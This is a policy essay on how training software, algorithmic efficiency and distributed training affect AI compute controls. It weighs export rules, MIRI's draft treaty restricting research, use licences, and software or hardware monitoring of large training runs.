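The factors before algorithmic efficiency multiply to give training compute, in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability that compute yields, compared with the methods of some starting year. If new methods need a third of the compute to reach the same capability, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same definition and counts improvements in training data as well as in methods.

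This argument is especially strong for a developer that cannot buy more chips. The earlier estimates of the cost of losing the software assumed that a developer could make up for slower training by renting more chip time at $2 an hour. A Chinese laboratory restricted by export controls may be unable to do that at any price. A fall in utilisation from 40% to 20% would then have the same effect on its training as losing half its chips.

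Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At full speed they could perform

10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The table shows how effective compute changes with the software and methods.

| Utilisation | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 1 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 9 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
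| 50% | 27 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |

Raising utilisation from 25% to 50% doubles the computation a developer gets from the same chips. At most one more doubling is possible after that, because a chip cannot exceed its peak speed, and large runs fall far short of 100% utilisation. Frontier training compute doubles about every five months, so doubling utilisation would give a developer a one-time gain equal to about five months of that growth.

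Software can also raise a chip's peak speed by using lower-precision numbers. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so this gives perhaps one more doubling of speed, if the model still trains well at the lower precision.

Algorithmic efficiency has no comparable limit. If it triples every year, the developer in the table can go from 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the equivalent of 10²⁷ in three years without buying more chips. This also weakens controls on chips. The 758 H100s that correspond to the threshold in the November 2026 rule could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. After three years of improvement at the same rate, they could train a model in the same 90 days that would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods.

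Restricting Megatron-LM would do little to slow improvements in algorithmic efficiency. A training framework mainly affects utilisation, while these improvements come mostly from model designs, training recipes and data, which developers can learn about from papers, published models and newly hired staff. A government that wanted to slow them would have to restrict research, which is a much bigger step than restricting a code repository.

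### How fast do methods improve?

In 2024, researchers from Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling about threefold a year, as MIT CSAIL reported. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023, relating performance to parameter count, amount of training data and date. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* adds that larger training runs contributed more to progress over that period than better methods did.

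That estimate falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study and wrote Epoch AI's later essay on the subject, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure capability better. One benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. They assumed that

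score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Once all the models are on one scale, researchers can compare how much compute it took to reach the same capability in different years.

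The main method gives a sixfold improvement per year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. Fitting the data differently gives 20 times per year, and direct comparisons between models give 2 to 400 times.

The highest of the main estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it selects the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The slope implies that the training compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

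Lines like these often rest on only a few models, so one unusual pair can distort them. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold improvement repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. Training compute has also become a poorer measure of cost, because reasoning models use much of their compute when they answer questions. A commenter made this point in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

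| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5–64 | Statistical model of language models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2–50 | Combined scale for 38 benchmarks |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16–60 times | 2–200, around an overall guess of 20 | Line through the most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI's essay, 2026 | 10 times | 2–50 | The writer's judgement of all the evidence |

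Industry insiders give similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4x per year. The evidence supports a several-fold gain per year, but nothing more exact.

### Do small developers get the same gains?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that large developers may gain much more from new methods than small ones. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the components combined gave a factor of only 7.9.

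They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending these trends to the largest models of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and training data accounts for a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these come to about 1,300, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else.

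If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from using two ideas at ever larger scale, and a developer with little compute gets only a small part of the benefit. Both ideas have been public for years, so no government could withdraw them now. However, Gundlach and colleagues used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP in any of these experiments, and they extrapolated the trend by a factor of at least 100,000 to get their results for 10²³ FLOP. The pattern might be different in larger experiments.

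Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data also explains a large part of the gains. Developers now filter web text carefully and have existing models write additional training material. In an early example of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities, using about 3% of the compute the larger one had needed.

Epoch AI thinks a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not catch up by being more efficient. The leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and they can copy ideas from smaller rivals just as the rivals copy theirs. Distillation helps the smaller developer more, perhaps enough to cut the compute it needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

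Ideas spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period has been American.

### Who benefits when training becomes more efficient?

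*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how new developers can keep reaching old levels of capability while the leaders stay ahead. Developers get more for their money as chips become cheaper and methods improve. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

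Such improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also improve the performance that a given budget buys, so developers that could already reach the old level can go beyond it (the performance effect).

Suppose that a dangerous ability requires 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Three developers each keep the same amount of compute:

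| Developer's compute | Improvement needed | Time until it can train the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 times | about 8 months |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 times | 2.7 years |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 200 times | 4.8 years |

After five years, all three developers can train the model with the dangerous ability, which none could do at the start. The largest still has ten times as much effective compute as the next, so the number of developers near the frontier hasn't changed.

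In the same example, if losing access to training software halved a small developer's utilisation, it would reach the dangerous ability roughly eight months later, or less than four months later if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year. Pilz and colleagues argue that such a delay matters because the leading developers discover a dangerous ability first and can use the time to prepare defences. But a control on software would provide this much time only if it halved utilisation, which is unlikely for anyone who already has a copy of Megatron-LM.

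Pilz and colleagues also discuss factors that their simple model leaves out. The leaders have been raising their spending faster than others and keeping more of their new methods secret, both of which widen the gap. The gap narrows where extra performance stops being useful, as with reading handwritten digits, which programs could do almost perfectly by the early 2000s.

### Can software make more chips usable?

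Some software lets a developer use more chips. It might join chips in distant places into one training run, or make it practical to train on chips that Nvidia didn't make.

Distance is a problem because groups of chips at different sites have to keep exchanging corrections to the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of corrections is about 140 gigabytes and takes about 11 seconds to send over a fast link of 100 gigabits per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites wait for an exchange after every one, the chips are idle more than half the time.

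In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far fewer exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. In the example, each exchange adds 11 seconds to 83 minutes of work. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of calculation. Each site also needs enough chips to hold the whole model.

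Small groups have used related methods to train models over the internet. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 on GPUs in several countries. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 another project reported training Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

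Large companies have trained much bigger models across several of their own data centres, connected by fast private links. Google did this for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

Gemini also shows that a developer can train a frontier model without Nvidia's chips, since Google uses its own TPUs. According to an April 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Google controls more AI computing power than any other company, largely because of its TPUs. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s. The largest known training run on Chinese chips is much smaller than Gemini's. In that run, Huawei used its Ascend chips to train Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters.

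| Model | Where the training ran | Training compute | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Several data centres | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 times smaller |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Several data centres, on TPUs | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 times smaller |
| Pangu Ultra | Ascend chips | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 times smaller |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | about 1,000 times smaller |
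| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² FLOP | about 8,000 times smaller |

The compute figures for the first three models are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for GPT-4.5 and Gemini are imprecise. Google has probably trained larger models on TPUs since, but it does not publish their training compute.

Training over the internet is therefore still far from making anyone a capable developer. Software can connect scattered chips, but somebody has to own or rent hundreds of thousands of them. Anyone who can afford that many would normally put them in a few large data centres.

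Software for other chips matters more, particularly in China, where it lets developers use chips that American export controls do not cover, such as Huawei's Ascend. But the software does not increase the number of Ascend chips that Huawei can get made.

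## Could unreleased methods, licences or built-in monitoring be used instead?

A government could slow the spread of new training methods by stopping researchers from publishing them, but it would then have to police research as well as software. Restrictive licences and built-in monitoring would be milder measures, but they would mostly affect people who already meant to follow the rules. None of these measures would require withdrawing code that is already public.

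### What laboratories keep to themselves

Leading laboratories already withhold a lot of technical information. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

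This secrecy limited what Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) could measure about the industry in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They found reliable training compute figures for only some recent models. They estimated how many researchers the top companies employ by counting the names on papers and announcements, such as 470 for GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3, but Anthropic and xAI had published too little to count.

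A company can impose secrecy about its training methods only on its own staff and partners, and people who change jobs take much of what they know with them. The value of secrecy also depends on what the company is hiding, because the chips' peak speed limits how much it can gain from better utilisation but not from better algorithmic efficiency.

BIS could turn some of this voluntary secrecy into a legal duty by sending a company an is-informed letter about an unreleased framework, like the one it sent Anthropic about two models. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a developer exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. A letter about source code would avoid that problem, since sending code abroad is an ordinary export, but BIS does not appear to have sent a letter of that kind. Such a letter would bind only its recipient, so a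 university or a foreign competitor could still publish the same idea.

### A draft treaty that would restrict research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team propose a much broader restriction. Their November 2025 draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the system under their joint control.

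The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The largest Apertus run used almost seven times the upper limit.

Scher and colleagues argue that limits on compute would not last without limits on research. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Under the treaty, people could keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At that rate, a model that takes 16 H100s today would take less than one after three years, and inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers.

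The treaty would therefore restrict research on:

- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the computing resources it needs;
- ways of spreading training over many sites that would let developers avoid monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute limits;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

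The technical body would classify each kind of restricted work as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

These rules would clearly cover some training software, such as DiLoCo, which lets distant sites train together with few exchanges and is close to what the second item describes. A pipeline schedule that raised utilisation from 40% to 45% is harder to classify, because it would save chip time without changing the number of FLOP a model needs. But any run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty counts parallelism strategies among the methods used to create frontier models. An engineer might therefore need permission to use the schedule in a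 large run, even if inventing it were unrestricted.

Each member state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. If the United States and China agreed that a site was suspicious, the host government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

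Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people work on frontier AI. They estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical. However, about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and many people who write training software work outside the top companies. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

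American nuclear law has been cited as a precedent for banning the publication of training methods. It treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing training methods would face the objections that Bernstein raised about encryption, and probably stronger ones, because it would cover papers and lectures as well as code.

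Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that their treaty would sacrifice useful technology and give governments powers they could abuse. They think the risk of human extinction outweighs these harms. Readers who think extinction is much less likely will find the treaty hard to justify, particularly for universities, which have the most to gain from cheaper training. The treaty would bind everyone in the member states, which would use export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, other means against non-members. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist, and no government appears to have adopted such a research ban since.

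### Could others rediscover a restricted method?

A ban that covered only some countries would achieve little if researchers elsewhere soon found the same methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing power those researchers would need. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, listed 36 methods used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total FLOP used in each method's original experiments and the speed of the hardware.

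About half of the methods would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half on hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically.

The methods behind training software follow a different pattern. Nine of the 36 are ways of training on many chips, six of which are in the table. The table converts Barnett's hardware figures into equivalent numbers of H100s, counting each as 989 trillion operations per second.

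| Method | Year | FLOP in the experiments | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, from Megatron-LM | 2019 | 7.0 × 10²² | 65 |
| ZeRO, the memory-saving method in DeepSpeed | 2019 | Negligible | 51 |
| Combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism | 2021 | Negligible | 485 |
| Fully sharded data parallelism, from PyTorch | 2023 | Negligible | 81 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 404 |
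| Pipeline schedule with almost no idle time | 2023 | Negligible | 5 |

Barnett seems to have used half the usual 16-bit speed for Nvidia's A100 chips, so the true figures for tests on those chips may be twice as high.

Most of these methods rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so engineers can test them with a few training steps instead of training a whole model. Those steps need many chips at once, however. A cap on total FLOP would hardly affect this research, but a cap on hardware could stop a small group from testing its ideas. Seven of the nine methods used more than the 16 H100s that the treaty would leave unmonitored, though two only just exceeded that number. A state with its own large clusters could still run the tests.

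The history of these methods also suggests that others would quickly rediscover a withheld method. Google published a form of pipeline parallelism in November 2018. Nvidia's tensor parallelism and Microsoft's ZeRO followed within three weeks of each other in the autumn of 2019. All three dealt with models too big for one chip. The pipeline schedule in the last row came from Singapore, so American secrecy would not have prevented it.

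Barnett's study leaves out failed attempts and the methods of closed laboratories, because he could count only the experiments that researchers reported. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Experiments are also getting bigger. If the trend continued, developing a typical new method in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and limits on compute at that level might slow research more.

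### When does publication help attackers more?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a way to decide which research is worth withholding. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 for fear of misuse and two master's students responded by building and publishing a copy.

Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have obtained it otherwise. It most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Publication helps defenders if it leads them to a remedy they can put in place with reasonable effort and expense.

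In computer security, disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the company can usually write a correction within weeks and send it to every user. Misuse of AI is often harder to remedy because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't simply stop recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would increase misuse more than it would prevent it. They do not weigh this against the wider benefits of open science.

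They also point out that papers, code and weights help different groups. A highly capable group can write its own code from a paper, so published code matters more to less capable groups. Weights matter most to groups that cannot afford to train a model.

For training software, the Goldilocks zone would contain organisations that have plenty of chips but few expert engineers. If Nvidia published a paper on a new method but kept the code private, these organisations would lose the most, while DeepSeek, which wrote its own framework, could soon catch up. Withholding code would therefore do more to limit the number of developers than to slow a rival state, although the earlier estimates suggest the effect would be small for anyone who can pay for a frontier run.

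Withholding code also has a drawback for security. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that open-source code helps defenders because flaws are hard to keep secret and more programmers can repair them. Training software has flaws too, and a hidden one could damage every model trained with it. Openness also gives outsiders some idea of what laboratories are working on, which they need to hold the laboratories to account.

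Researchers often defend publication by saying someone else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and ask what policy would be best if the whole field followed it. The AI field does not appear to have agreed on such a policy for training methods, so each laboratory decides for itself whether to publish.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer could instead publish its code under a licence that forbids certain uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed licences that would make such conditions legally enforceable for software. Many of these are known as Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). Typical clauses forbid unlawful surveillance, discrimination or the use of generated text to deceive people. A licence for training software could in principle also forbid training a model for cyberattacks,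 or any training run above a set number of FLOP.

Developers have adopted behavioural-use licences mainly for finished models. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examines licences in more than 170,000 model repositories and finds that use of these clauses is growing but that there is no single standard. An online tool described in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) lets developers choose their own clauses and apply them to a model, an application or source code.

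None of the main training frameworks appears to have adopted such a licence. The BigScience project, an international group of researchers, put use restrictions on BLOOM, the language model it released in 2022. But it published its training software, which combined Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, on permissive terms.

The copyright owner has to enforce the licence, usually by suing, because governments and victims of misuse normally cannot sue under it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit limited this to conditions connected with the rights that copyright protects, such as copying and distribution. A clause banning use for surveillance might therefore be enforceable only as a contract, which generally gives the owner weaker remedies.

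The owner also has to discover a breach of the licence. Training happens on private machines, and the finished model may not show which framework produced it. A user can avoid the licence by keeping an older version, or by writing new code from the published methods, as PyTorch's engineers did for TorchTitan.

A licence may achieve little abroad, as Meta's experience with Llama shows. Meta (2024) told US officials that its licence for open models prohibits a range of harmful uses. According to heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*, Llama has been put to military use in China, although its terms forbid this. Meta would have had to pursue a military user through Chinese courts to enforce those terms. A licence on training software would have the same weakness, and would mainly bind companies and universities that have assets or a reputation to protect in countries where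 the owner can sue.

### Could a licence bring public code under the EAR?

A licence could have stronger legal force if it removed the code's "published" status, which depends on the public being free to pass the code on. BIS could then punish violations itself. Whether a licence would remove that status depends on what it restricts.

Ordinary open-source conditions do not seem to stop code from counting as published. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* treats the foundation's projects as published, and these include Linux, which has a copyleft licence. The effect of restrictions on use is less certain. A RAIL licence typically lets people share the code with anybody but requires them to pass on the list of forbidden uses. Because anybody can still receive the code, it would probably count as published. *The Open-Weight Paradox* assumes that Llama counts as published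 despite Meta's conditions. BIS does not appear to have ruled on the question.

By contrast, suppose Nvidia released the next Megatron-LM under a licence that let anyone download it but forbade them to give it to companies on the Entity List. On the plain wording of the rule, this limit on redistribution is a restriction on further dissemination, so the code would become subject to the EAR, like private code.

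Nvidia would have little reason to use such a licence. It would have to check who was downloading the code, since letting a listed company take a copy could be an illegal export, and it could avoid this duty by deleting one clause from the licence. A government would therefore have to order companies to use such licences, in which case it might as well amend the definition of "published".

The French consultancy inno3 warns in *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* that the choice of licence can affect a program's status under US and EU export controls. It lists the absence of restrictions on use among the EU's criteria for exempting public code, which could be a problem for RAIL licences because they restrict use. However, the EU's definition refers only to restrictions on further dissemination. According to inno3, China's export control law and its 2024 rules on dual-use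 goods contain no exemption for public code, so Chinese authorities could restrict a framework such as MindSpeed whatever its licence allowed.

### Reports from the training software itself

Training software could also report large runs to an authority. Frameworks already record much of what a report would need, including the number of chips, the size of the model and the speed of each step. Nvidia could add a few lines of code to Megatron-LM to estimate a run's total FLOP from these figures and send a message once the total passed, say, 10²⁵.

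A user with the source code could just as easily delete the lines that send the message, or change the program so that it always reports a small run. Blocking the cluster's internet connection would also work. Once one person published a modified version, everyone else could use it. Volunteers already distribute VSCodium, a version of Microsoft's open-source code editor that leaves out the company's usage tracking.

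Nvidia could hide the reporting function in a closed component and make the rest of the program depend on it. Users would then have a reason to replace the component or stay with an older version, and the software would no longer be fully open.

Reporting software would cover only developers who chose to leave it switched on. It might still save honest developers some work. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, and an automatic log would help the developer calculate that total. This legal duty falls on the developer, so it applies whatever software the developer uses. No government or major framework appears to have made reporting by the training software itself compulsory.

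### Monitoring through hardware and inspection

Checks on hardware are harder to evade because the user does not control every part of the system. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to verify that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run:

1. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights from the chip's memory.
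2. The developer keeps enough records of the run to prove to an inspector how training produced those weights.
3. Authorities monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

In Shavit's design, firmware takes the snapshots, so deleting a line from Megatron-LM would not stop them. A developer who lied about a training run would have to invent records that matched the snapshots. Making such records reliable proof of a run is itself a research problem, and Shavit wanted to solve it without exposing a company's data or model to the inspectors. The design would not apply to consumer devices.

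Under the MIRI treaty, inspectors could use cameras, measure a data centre's power and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared job to see whether the results matched. They could also restrict the connections between chips. Training needs much faster links than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers while making large-scale training impractical.

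The treaty's limit on unmonitored hardware also works through speed. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the level at which the treaty bans training. A developer could try to join many small clusters over the internet, which is one reason why the treaty would also restrict research on distributed training.

For runs above 10²² FLOP, developers would have to show the technical body all their training code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would check the code against the list of approved techniques and give written permission before training began. The inspectors would examine the training software, but their power to refuse a run would come from their access to the chips.

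Scher and colleagues think current chips have too many security weaknesses for remote monitoring. Owners could tamper with the firmware or refuse to update it. Until the technology improves, Scher and colleagues would station inspectors at data centres or have the chips switched off. That would be expensive, and companies and armed forces would worry about foreign inspectors learning their secrets.

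These checks would bind anyone who owned or rented a large cluster, whichever framework they used, but would miss chips that smugglers had kept off the register. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre owners monitor their chips, including their location. No government appears to require chips to keep the record of training runs that Shavit proposed.
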